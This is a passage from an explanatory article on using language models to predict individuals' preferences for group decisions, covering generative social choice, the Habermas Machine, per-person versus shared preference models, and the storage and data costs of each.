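Fish and colleagues tested the predictions on the five ready-made statements, because the participants had already rated them. For each participant, they hid one statement, left the other four in the prompt and asked GPT-4o to predict the missing rating. Repeating this for every participant and statement gave 500 predictions, which differed from the real ratings by 0.93 points on average.

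The procedure needs only the order of the ratings, so an average error of nearly one point does not by itself matter. Fish and colleagues therefore also took pairs of predictions, each for one participant's rating of one statement, and checked whether the higher prediction went with the higher real rating. They left out pairs with equal real ratings and counted pairs with equal predictions as half right. GPT-4o ordered 86.7% of the pairs correctly, and it seldom got the order wrong when the real ratings were more than one point apart.

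A model could do well on this test with little information about individuals, for example by predicting ratings only from each statement's popularity. Such a model would predict the same rating for everyone who read a given statement, so it would score 50% on pairs in which two people rate the same statement. GPT-4o scored 83.3% on those pairs. A model that predicted ratings only from how generous each participant is would score 50% on pairs in which one person rates two statements, and GPT-4o scored 87.4% on those.

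Fish and colleagues conclude that the model captures how a particular person responds to a particular statement, though the two scores don't strictly prove this. A model that added a popularity score to a generosity score, like the Community Notes formula without its viewpoint factors, could beat 50% on both kinds of pair. But it would put the five statements in the same order for everyone. About 60 of the 100 participants liked one of the two pro-choice statements best, while 15 preferred the one that called for a ban, so any single order would be badly wrong for many people. Such a model therefore seems unlikely to reach 87.4%.

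When the procedure decides whom a statement represents, it compares different people's ratings of that statement, so the 83.3% figure matters most at this step. The predictions put about one pair in six in the wrong order. A system like the Habermas Machine needs each person's own ranking, so it depends more on the kind of accuracy that the 87.4% figure measures.

The test was easier than the real task in at least one respect. The ready-made statements mostly took clearly different positions, from legal and accessible to illegal, whereas a system that writes many candidates has to compare statements that are nearly the same. The exception was the two pro-choice statements, and participants' ratings of them had a correlation of 0.88. When the system hid one of these ratings, GPT-4o still had the other and could have predicted the hidden one well without learning much from the free text, so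 a fairer test would hide both.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted without fine-tuning, predicted rankings worse than a small fine-tuned model. But Gemini received only one opinion from each person, while GPT-4o received five free-text answers and four explained ratings on the same scale it had to predict. Nobody has run the two predictors on the same people, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

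### What a fair slate has to do

Each statement in a slate of *k* statements for *n* participants should represent about *n/k* people. For example, with five statements and 100 participants, each statement should represent about 20 people. Fish and colleagues treat a statement as a description of a whole viewpoint, so they judge a slate by how well one statement describes each person rather than by each person's average agreement with the slate.

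The fairness requirement in generative social choice is *balanced justified representation*. A slate of *k* statements meets it if each of the *n* participants can be matched to one of the statements, with *n/k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if it has at least *n/k* members and there is a statement α and a rating θ such that every member rates α at θ or higher but rates their assigned statement below θ.

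A group has no complaint if even one member is satisfied, but the rule also applies to every smaller group inside a large one. Suppose 60 of 100 people would all give some statement at least a 5. If 20 of them were assigned statements they rated below 5, those 20 could complain on their own, so the rule allows at most 19 of the 60 to be assigned such statements. A group of only 19 people who share a view has no claim under the rule.

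Suppose a library asks six residents about its opening hours and wants three statements, each representing two of them. The possible statements are to open in the evenings, open on Sundays, extend hours generally, or keep the present hours and spend the money on books. The residents' ratings, from 0 to 6, are as follows.

| | Evenings | Sundays | Longer hours | Present hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
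| Dev | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Ella | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Finn | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Gita | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Hugo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Iris | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Mean** | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The three statements with the highest mean ratings all favour opening for longer. Hugo and Iris would have a valid complaint about a slate of those three, because they make up a third of the residents, both rate "present hours" at 4 or higher, and neither rates anything on the slate above 2.

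### How the procedure builds the slate

Fish and colleagues' procedure adds one statement per round. Each round considers only people not yet assigned a statement, and uses a generative query to find the statement whose *n/k*th-highest rating among them is greatest. It then uses discriminative queries to find the *n/k* of those people who like that statement best, and assigns them to it.

For the six residents, *n/k* is 2, so the procedure compares the statements by their second-highest rating. In the first round this is 6 for Evenings, 5 for Sundays, 5 for Longer hours and 4 for Present hours. Evenings wins, and Dev and Ella leave. Among the other four residents, the second-highest ratings are 2, 5, 4 and 4, in the same order, so Sundays wins and Finn and Gita leave. Hugo and Iris remain, and Present hours wins because the lower of their two ratings for it, a 4, is higher than for any other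 statement. The final slate is Evenings, Sundays and Present hours, and each resident rates their assigned statement 4 or higher.

The statement with the highest mean rating, "Longer hours", is not on the slate. It is a decent compromise for four people, but each of them has a more specific statement they like at least as much. Fish and colleagues intended this because they wanted slates to show what different people think, and a list of inoffensive compromises would show little of that range.

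This procedure always gives a fair slate. The proof starts with any group of at least *n/k* people who all rate some statement α at θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which one of them leaves, the whole group is still waiting, so α's *n/k*th-highest rating among the people waiting is at least θ. The generative query returns the statement with the highest *n/k*th-highest rating, so that rating is also at least θ for the chosen statement. The person who leaves is among the *n/k* people who rated the chosen statement highest, so they rated it at θ or higher. At least one member is therefore satisfied, and the group has no valid complaint. The argument covers every possible statement, including ones that nobody has written.

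The original theory assumes that both kinds of query return exact answers. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended it to approximate answers in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025).

### Why not an older fairness rule?

Voting theorists already had a rule called *justified representation*, in which each person can point to any statement on the slate they agree with. Suppose two-thirds of a group want longer hours and one-third don't, and the slate has one statement in favour and two against. Everybody can find a statement they agree with, so the slate satisfies the older rule, even though the minority has twice as many statements as the majority. The slate fails the balanced version because each statement has to represent a third of the group, which would leave half of the people who want longer hours with a statement they oppose.

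Stronger rules avoid this problem by adding up each person's ratings across the whole slate, but this favours vague statements. If Dev rates two vague statements 2 each, their total of 4 is higher than the 3 he gives one precise statement. Such a rule can therefore reject a slate that gives each person a precise description of their view.

Fish and colleagues also considered letting a group complain whenever all its members would prefer another statement to their own, without a shared threshold θ. They found a case with six people and three statements in which every possible slate would face a complaint. Adding the threshold weakens the rule enough that some slate can always satisfy it.

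### Writing the candidates

No real model can search every possible statement, so the generative query is much harder than the discriminative one. Fish and colleagues first asked the model for a statement that a given number of people would like, but changing the number hardly changed the statements. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also found that statements written for many people at once tended to be bland.

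The system has to find *r* people who could agree and write a statement they would all accept. GPT-4o was good at writing the statement but poor at finding the people, so the system uses a separate method to find them. GPT-4o summarises each participant's free-text answers as bullet points, and the system picks 50 of these points at random. GPT-4o then rates how well each point fits each participant, which gives every participant a list of 50 numbers. Standard clustering methods use these lists to group people with similar views, and GPT-4o writes a statement for each cluster.

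To choose a statement, the system predicts how each participant not yet assigned one would rate every candidate. It picks the candidate whose *r*th-highest predicted rating is highest and keeps the others for later rounds. For example, the third statement on the final abortion slate was generated in the first round.

Every round therefore relies on the discriminative query, first to choose a statement and then to choose the people it represents. This takes many predictions. In the 2023 version, one experiment with groups of 40 people used 8,000 predictions and cost about $500 at GPT-4's prices at the time.

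That experiment compared ways of writing candidates. Statements written for six people with similar views scored higher than statements written for five random people, one random person or all 40. The best of the four statements scored higher still, and it was the one for six similar people only about a third of the time. But the participants never saw these statements, so Fish and colleagues scored them with predicted ratings. The experiment therefore supports using several sources only to the extent that the predictor is accurate on new statements.

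### Can the method handle a much larger group?

A generative query needs information about everyone in the set it is given, and a prompt has limited space. GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens, enough for the summaries of 100 people but not of 10,000. Fish and colleagues prove that getting around this limit by showing the model fewer people at a time can fail.

Suppose there are 100 participants, a slate of five statements, and a limit of 16 people per query to the model. One statement would please all 100 people, but every group of 16 also has a niche statement that pleases only its members. Both statements are perfect answers to a query about that group, so the model might return only niche ones. Five niche statements please at most 80 people. The other 20 like nothing on the slate and would all have accepted the popular statement, and 20 people are just enough for a valid complaint.

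In the worst case, meeting the guarantee is impractical even with larger samples. With 10,000 participants and a slate of four statements, a model that can process 1,250 people at a time could need more than 10⁹⁰ queries.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are contrived. Real opinions have patterns, and there is no separate statement for every random set of 16 people. They measure the complexity of opinions with the *VC dimension*, a standard concept from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of possible participants for which every subset has a statement that its members, and nobody else in the set, rate above some threshold. If opinions varied along three axes, such as social, economic and religious views, and people preferred statements closer to their own position, the VC dimension would be 4.

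When the VC dimension *d* is finite, the system can show the model a random sample of participants in each round and still produce a fair slate with probability 1 − δ. The required sample size is at most a constant times

$$k^4 \left(d + \log \frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

The number of participants doesn't appear in this formula, so in principle a sample size that works for a city would also work for a country. But for five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. That many summaries would not fit into GPT-4o's prompt. Much smaller samples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they are. The abortion study didn't need a sample because it used the summaries of all 100 participants.

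### How people judged the finished slate

Fish and colleagues recruited 110 people for the survey. They removed four whom they suspected of using a chatbot, including one whose answer contained the words "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o", and two who made almost no effort. From the rest they chose 100 who matched the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though the sample was younger than that population.

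Three of the five statements on the slate say that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The last says abortion should not be used as birth control but should be allowed when the mother's life is in danger or, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. Three of five is about the right share for the roughly 60 participants who had preferred a pro-choice example. The eight or so who had preferred a time limit after the first trimester got no statement of their own, but a group that small isn't entitled to one.

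The slate includes three very similar pro-choice statements because a proportional slate gives each view a number of statements in proportion to how common it is. This leaves less room for variety, so an organiser who wanted to see the full range of opinion would need a different rule.

To test the slate, Fish and colleagues recruited 100 new people, selected in the same way. These people rated the slate's five statements and five from a simpler method, in which GPT-4o received all 100 original questionnaires in one prompt and wrote five beliefs that as many people as possible would agree with. For each slate, the researchers then used the new ratings to match 20 people to each statement as favourably as possible.

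| | Procedure's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their statement "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| Rated it "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

84 of 100 people felt their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the simpler slate. Their average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so they weren't generous raters in general. But the procedure's lead is small, and another sample of 100 could plausibly reverse it. Most of the high ratings seem to come from having five competent statements of common views on a familiar topic, and GPT-4o could write those from a single prompt.

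The procedure's slate did better than the single-prompt slate on the fairness test the procedure was designed for. Fish and colleagues used the statements on each slate as alternatives to the other slate, and looked for the largest group that would have a complaint if it were big enough. For the procedure's slate, the largest group was five people who wanted abortion banned in all cases. For the single-prompt slate, it was nine people who preferred one of the procedure's pro-choice statements. Neither group was close to the 20 people needed for a valid complaint. The search covered only five alternatives per slate, so it can't rule out a complaint based on some other statement.

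The 2023 survey on chatbots had a higher result, with 93 of 100 people in a new sample feeling that their statement captured their view "mostly" or "perfectly". That doesn't mean the method has become worse, because the older survey used a five-level scale and a topic that was easier to agree on, and several of its statements covered privacy and user control. The abortion survey's scale had more levels at the top so that people could separate a statement they broadly agreed with from one that matched their view in detail.

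Neither fresh sample tested the predictions directly, because the people in them had no survey answers to predict from and the matching used their real ratings. The results showed that the slate suited people like the original participants, which could be true even if the system had misjudged many of those participants.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that the participants themselves vote on the slate. People would rate the slate alongside statements proposed by other participants, and they would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. This check would cover far fewer statements than the theorem does, but it would use real ratings instead of predicted ones.

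## Does anyone train a separate model for each person, and what is gained?

Some researchers do train a *separate model* for each person, meaning a preference model whose trained weights are used only for that person and fitted to their data. The Habermas Machine and generative social choice don't, although some descriptions suggest otherwise. For example, Revel and Pénigaud write that each Habermas Machine participant first ranks statements on an unrelated issue, and that "a personalized reward model (PRM)" is trained for each participant on those rankings. But their next sentence says the PRM learns how much "a person with a given preference statement" will like each candidate, which fits a shared model better.

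The name "personalized reward model" probably caused the mistake, and Tessler and colleagues still use it in their 2026 essay. Training the model on rankings may have added to the confusion, but the researchers pooled rankings from many people.

If a system can make predictions about someone who supplied no training data, as the Habermas Machine does, it isn't using a separate model trained for that person, because training one would require their data.

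### Digital representatives share their weights

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for absent participants. They trained one model shared by everybody at each of two sizes, 1 billion and 30 billion weights. They describe this as fine-tuning "on a personalized level" to represent specific individuals, which sounds like one model per person.

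Each representative only writes the critique that a participant would have written of a draft group statement. The model receives the question, the participant's opinion and the draft, and optionally other information about the person. The training data were 5,484 critiques by 1,828 people from the Habermas Machine project, and the test used 462 other people and different questions. The large model performed best after only ten training steps of 128 examples each, so it was trained on at most 1,280 critiques, fewer than one per person. That is too few to learn much about each individual, so the model learned how people in general get from an opinion to a critique.

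Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative has to lead to a group outcome that the participants would value equally, even if it doesn't reproduce a person's exact words. Matching every word is too strict a standard because much of the wording makes no difference to the result, but it can also be too lax because small errors may grow as the discussion goes on.

They tested this by having the Habermas Machine revise a statement twice, once using the real critiques and once using simulated ones, and comparing the scores its own reward model gave the two revisions. The scores fell little or not at all when the simulated critiques came from the fine-tuned models, but fell significantly when they came from the same models before fine-tuning.

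No participants read these revisions, so the result depends on the reward model's scores. The test is also weak for people with unusual views. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's critique, a second language model acting as judge found little difference between the representatives. They attribute this to the Habermas Machine, which they observed disregarding outlying critiques.

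One participant wrote that a wealth tax should be mandatory but not so severe that rich people leave. The large fine-tuned model generated a response containing the same point. The small model's response contained only agreement and a remark that the statement captured the nuances, which would have given the mediator no useful information. Jarrett and colleagues intend the representatives for simulating and improving decision procedures, not for replacing people in real decisions.

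### Virtual democracy did fit individual models

The clearest examples of separate models predate these systems. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) fitted a model to each of 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. It used about 18.3 million of their choices between two outcomes.

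Each model was a list of 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's utility for that person. If $\beta_i$ is person *i*'s list of weights, and *x* and *z* are the features of two outcomes, the probability that the person chooses *x* is

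$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to convert a difference in utility into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 84%. In a simplified example, someone who cares only about the number of people spared, with a weight of 0.5 per person, would have an 84% chance of choosing to spare three people over one.

These were separate models, each fitted only to one person's choices. But each person had made only about 14 choices, which can't determine 23 weights. Many different sets of weights would fit the same choices equally well but predict different choices in a new dilemma. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, Noothigattu and colleagues found that models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right group winner 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for models fitted to 100 choices per voter.

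Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that everyone's weights came from a common distribution, so each person's data helped fit everyone else's model. This approach predicted the Moral Machine choices more accurately, but the models were no longer independent of each other.

Noothigattu and colleagues also replaced the individual models with a single model before the decision, by averaging their weights, because a car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second. They proved that with this averaged model, the option with the highest average utility is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never hurts an option's chances when it gains support. Most common rules meet these conditions.

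This makes the decision fast but removes the choice between voting rules. On the library committee, children's books won by mean rating and Sunday opening won by the Schulze method. If the members' ratings were averaged first, every difference between Ana, Ben and Chloe would be treated as random variation around one common view, and books would win under the Schulze method too. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote based on the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures don't measure how well the individual models matched the people.

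In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe a method in which each participant built a computational model of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. According to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), each model ranked the options and Borda count combined the rankings. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that must decide which of hundreds of organisations should receive each food donation. A few dozen people took part, including donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff.

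Many of these participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. So separate models can work well when a small number of committed people each answer many questions about the same kind of decision.

A kidney-exchange study from the same period pooled everyone's answers instead. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) described eight invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits and whether they had had skin cancer. Each of 289 people chose between the patients in every possible pair, which gave 8,092 comparisons. The study then fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each patient profile.

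The algorithm used the scores only to break ties between plans that achieved the maximum number of transplants. Even so, in simulations it matched patients with the highest-scoring profile almost twice as often as those with the lowest. Changing the scores made little difference as long as their order stayed the same. Since everyone had judged all 28 pairs, Freedman and colleagues could have counted each person's preferences directly and held a vote without any model.

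All three projects described their options with a short list of features chosen in advance. No such list exists for a new statement, such as a paragraph about library opening hours. A group could use a text embedding instead, but embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each person's model would need a weight for each number. Since 14 answers were too few for 23 weights, a model with this many weights would need far more answers.

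### When is a person's own data enough?

Using only a person's own data prevents the majority from influencing the prediction, but it makes the prediction more sensitive to chance. Suppose that Ben's liking for proposals to extend opening hours is measured by the average rating he would give them in the long run. His individual ratings vary around this average with a variance of 1. If a system estimates the average from four of his ratings, the expected squared error is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

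The system could instead ignore Ben's ratings and use the group's mean, which it can estimate precisely with data from many people. The squared error is then the squared distance between Ben's true number and that mean. If Ben is a typical member whose true number is 0.3 from the mean, the error is 0.09. If Chloe's true number is one point from the mean, the error for her is 1.

Many statistical methods combine a person's own average with the group mean. Suppose nine-tenths of the group are like Ben and one-tenth are like Chloe, but the system doesn't know who is who. The average squared distance from the mean is (0.9 × 0.09) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.181. The best fixed blend then gives a person's own average a weight of 0.181 ÷ (0.181 + 0.25), or 42%, and the group mean 58%.

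| Expected squared error | Ben | Chloe | Average over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own four ratings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group mean | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Blend | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The blend is by far the most accurate on average, and it is also the most accurate for Ben. But Chloe's prediction would be more accurate using only her own ratings. An organiser who looked only at average accuracy would choose the blend and might not notice that it made the prediction worse for Chloe, whose views are unusual.

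More data reduces this conflict. Ben would need 12 ratings before his own average beat the group mean, while Chloe would need two. With 40 ratings each, the best blend gives a person's own data 88% weight. Chloe's error with the blend then falls to 0.034, compared with 0.025 from her own ratings alone.

A language model that reads what people write can pull its predictions for Chloe towards people who wrote similar things, rather than towards the same mean as everyone else's. This causes a large error only if she also differs from those people.

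### A comparison of eight methods

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test with language models. It compares eight ways of predicting which of two texts a person would prefer, including one pooled reward model, a separate reward model for each person, and a shared model with a small vector fitted to each person. Most of the methods used Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights.

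They used three datasets. Personal-LLM contains the choices of eight simulated users, each of which is an existing reward model. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style. Only TL;DR contains human judgements, made by the five people who had compared the most pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of choices that three of the methods predicted correctly with the smallest and largest amounts of training data.

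| Dataset and training examples | Pooled | Separate | Shared, with a vector per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, 1,000 | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| Personal-LLM, 100,000 | 74 | 86 | 88 |
| P-SOUPS, 1,000 | 50 | 74 | 55 |
| P-SOUPS, 50,000 | 49 | 80 | 86 |
| TL;DR, 1,000 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| TL;DR, 35,000 | 64 | 62 | 68 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that separate models are a strong baseline, and that methods that learn from all users can improve on them by up to 6 percentage points. The results depend heavily on how much people disagree. Every pair in P-SOUPS had at least one user who disagreed with the others, so the pooled model did no better than chance. The separate models led by the most when data was scarcest, because other users' choices were mostly misleading.

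The real people in TL;DR agreed with each other much more. A majority vote would have matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and separate models did about as well as the pooled one. An existing reward model, with no training on these five people, scored 65%, higher than both. The evidence for separate models therefore comes from simulated users, who are perfectly consistent and, in P-SOUPS, were designed to disagree. People discussing abortion or taxes probably disagree more than people judging summaries, but they are less consistent than simulated users.

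User 8, a simulated user in Personal-LLM, agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices correctly, the shared model with vectors 57%, and the separate model 71%. For six of the other seven users, the shared model with vectors beat the separate model, by up to 15 points. As with Ben and Chloe, sharing helped most people and harmed the outlier.

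A shared model can also protect such a user if it is given some of each user's earlier choices. One such model predicted 81% of user 8's choices, the best result of all. It was less dependable for others, and scored below 50% for two of the eight users.

Dong and colleagues also tried to adapt the pooled model to new users by training it further on 30 to 300 of each user's choices. Accuracy was 71% to 73%, slightly below the unchanged model's 74%. The method that takes a user's earlier choices as input reached 83% with only 30 of them. So a few hundred comparisons may be too few to make retraining worthwhile.

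Training on personal preferences can also damage other abilities. Dong and colleagues report declines of up to 20% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers safe and correct chatbot replies to worse ones. Their detailed figures show declines for the pooled model as well as for separate models. After training on P-SOUPS, separate models fell from 92% to 82% on safety and from 84% to 77% on reasoning, while the pooled model fell further, to 70% and 58%. Training on TL;DR did not harm the separate models.

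These experiments are only indirect evidence about group decisions, because they tested preferences between chatbot replies or summaries, not group statements. They also used more data per person than a deliberation could realistically collect. The smallest training set had 1,000 examples. Even if those covered all the users together, there would be at least 125 per person, compared with about ten per participant for Bakker and colleagues.

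### Influence, deletion and control

Separate models could also protect against manipulation. If each model learns only from its owner, nobody else can change the prediction for Ana by submitting misleading ratings. But a shared model gives the same protection if its training ended before the group met, as in the Habermas Machine and generative social choice. In both systems, Chloe's answers affect which statements the system writes, but not how it predicts Ana's reaction to a given statement.

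Neither design protects people from influences that were there before they joined. The Habermas Machine reflects its UK training data, and a separate model built on Llama 2 starts from weights trained on a vast amount of other people's writing. If its owner supplies little data, the model's predictions will mostly follow those starting weights, so keeping out the influence of the group's majority doesn't make a model neutral.

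Separate models make deletion easy, because an organiser can delete one person's weights without changing anyone else's. Deletion is just as easy with a shared model that uses conditioning, if the person only took part in a discussion. Their opinion or questionnaire is stored as text, and deleting it leaves nothing about them in the model. Deletion is difficult if the person's ratings helped to train the shared model, because removing their influence completely generally means training the model again without them.

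A stronger argument for separate models is that they give people control over their own model, at least when the models are simple. A person can read a list of 23 weights and object to one that looks wrong. Nobody can do this with the millions of weights in a language model, even if they all belong to one person. Low and colleagues give Habermolt users control in other ways. Users can edit their agent's notes, and they can also connect an agent that they run themselves, with a language model of their choice.

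People who ran their own agents didn't get more individual opinions, though. Opinions from these outside agents were about as similar to each other (0.747) as those that Habermolt's own agents wrote without a topic interview (0.745).

Owning a model also doesn't guarantee any power over the decision. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* argues that people who contribute parts of an AI system have a legitimate claim on how it is used. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and stress that they did not put collective governance into practice. The organiser of a group decision could likewise hold 5,000 separate models and still choose the candidates, the voting rule and whether to accept the result.

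### What would it cost for 5,000 people?

In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning a separate language model for each user "computationally infeasible" and instead use shared models with a written summary of each person's preferences. Whether it is feasible depends on the number of people and what each person's model contains.

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes. Full copies for 5,000 people would take up 70 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks, but a drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second would take almost four hours to load them all once. The objection is much more convincing for a chatbot with ten million users, where full copies would take up 140,000 terabytes.

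Dong and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, instead of storing full copies of the model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Many of the weights in Llama 2 form tables with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers each. LoRA represents the change to such a table as the product of two narrow tables, in this case 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain only 131,072 numbers.

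The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 32 layers. If an organiser adapts two tables in each layer, a common choice, each person's adapter has about 8.4 million numbers. Everyone can share one copy of the original model, and the system loads only the adapter of the person whose rating it is predicting.

| Stored for each person | Size per person | Size for 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | 14 GB | 70 TB |
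| Adapter | 17 MB | 84 GB |
| Ten numbers | 20 bytes | 100 kB |

The adapters would fit on an ordinary laptop, and the same drive could load all of them in 17 seconds. Ten numbers per person, attached to a shared model, would take less space than a photograph. A typical opinion from the Habermas Machine experiments is about 400 bytes, so one from each of 5,000 people would take about 2 megabytes.

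Training separate models is also feasible for a group of this size. If fitting one adapter took five minutes, fitting 5,000 would take about 17 days on one processor, or less than a day on 20. The scarce resource is people's time. An organiser who collected ten comparisons from each participant would have ten examples for fitting each adapter's 8.4 million numbers.

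## How can one shared model still tell people apart?

Several designs train one large model on everybody's data and store only a learned vector, a few weights or a short written summary for each person. They need far less data from each person than a separate model would. The vector and the weights are *per-person parameters*, a small set of numbers fitted to one person and attached to a shared model. The choice of design affects what a newcomer has to supply, how well the model handles unusual views, and whether people can check what the system has stored about them.

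### A learned vector

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds extra vectors, usually ten, in front of the text, and these differ from person to person. They work like a ten-word description of the person, but they don't correspond to real words. Training adjusts them, together with the language model, to fit the choices each person has made.

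Each person's vectors are the sum of a generic component, which everyone shares, and a personal offset. Part of the training uses the generic component alone, so that it captures what people tend to have in common. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each come to about 41,000 numbers per person. A more compact version stores only 10 or 100 weights per person and uses them to build that person's vectors from the same number of shared vectors.

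Li and colleagues first tested the method on a case with a known answer. They took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices with invented ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had learned the rule behind the choices rather than copied examples. It also took the rule too far, since a real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary.

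A second test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 chatbots and rated the replies. The personalized model's replies beat an ordinary model's 62% to 66% of the time, although both models had received what people wrote about themselves. But GPT-4o was the judge, and it judged only 76 replies per version, written for 20 people.

A newcomer has no personal offset, so the model relies on the generic part and any text the newcomer has written. It makes the same predictions for any two newcomers who have written nothing. An organiser could fit an offset to a newcomer's choices, but ten comparisons are far too few to fit its 41,000 numbers. Someone with unusual views has the same problem, because the vectors can represent those views only if the model has a lot of data to fit them. Nobody can read the vectors or correct them by hand.

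### Weights on shared features

A simpler design scores every statement on a few features that are the same for everyone, and stores how much each person cares about each feature. If $\phi_k(s)$ is statement *s*'s score on feature *k*, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight person *i* puts on that feature, the predicted score is

$$r_i(s) = w_{i1}\phi_1(s) + w_{i2}\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_{iK}\phi_K(s)$$

Suppose the library committee's statements differ in how convenient they make the library for working adults and how much they benefit children. Ana's weights are 2 for convenience and 1 for children. Chloe's are 0.5 and 2.

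| | Convenience | Children | Ana's score | Chloe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Books | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Roof | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

Ana's score for Books is (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 5. She ranks the statements Sunday, Books, Roof, while Chloe ranks them Books, Roof, Sunday. The Bradley-Terry formula gives Ana a 73% chance of preferring Sunday to Books, and Chloe less than a 1% chance.

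A language model then writes a fourth statement, proposing a children's story hour on Sundays. If it scores 2 for convenience and 3 for children, each woman's predicted score is 7, higher than for any of the original three. The system can therefore predict that both women would put this statement first, before either has read it.

The formula resembles the one behind Community Notes, but here a language model computes a statement's features from its text, so they are available before anyone has rated the statement. Unlike in the virtual democracy projects, researchers don't have to choose the features, because training finds the ones that best explain people's choices.

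Three research teams published versions of this design in 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing reward model that turns a text into 4,096 numbers, and learns how to reduce these to a few feature scores. It fits the features and everybody's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry penalty. For a newcomer, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, which is much easier because there are only a few numbers to find and no risk of getting stuck on a poor solution.

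Bose and colleagues tested how often their method predicted which of two texts a newcomer would prefer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Choices from each newcomer | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 9 | 86 | 93 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64 | 67 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61 | 71 |

The PersonalLLM result comes from a test that favours the method. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) creates each simulated user by taking a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, so these users fit the formula by construction, which real people may not. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to reproduce human behaviour closely. On the Reddit summaries, where real people made the choices, LoRe led by between two and three points.

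A later test on PersonalLLM didn't find the same advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports 88.6% for LoRe on newcomers among the most varied users, slightly below the pooled model's 90.5%. A method that also tracks the uncertainty in each person's weights reached 95.1%. The formula can evidently work well on these users, but its gain over the pooled model depends on how researchers fit it and how carefully they train the pooled model.

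### Choosing what to ask a newcomer

The second version, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), bases each question on the newcomer's earlier answers. After every answer, the system identifies the combination of weights that is still most uncertain. It then generates two texts that differ mainly in that respect, and the person chooses the one they prefer. If Ana's answers had already established how much she cares about convenience, the next two texts would be equally convenient but differ in what they offered children. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

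Most of these experiments used language models to simulate people. With these simulated users, the method needed about one twenty-fifth as many answers as a separate model for each person to reach the same accuracy. With 40 answers per person, using more than six features helped little.

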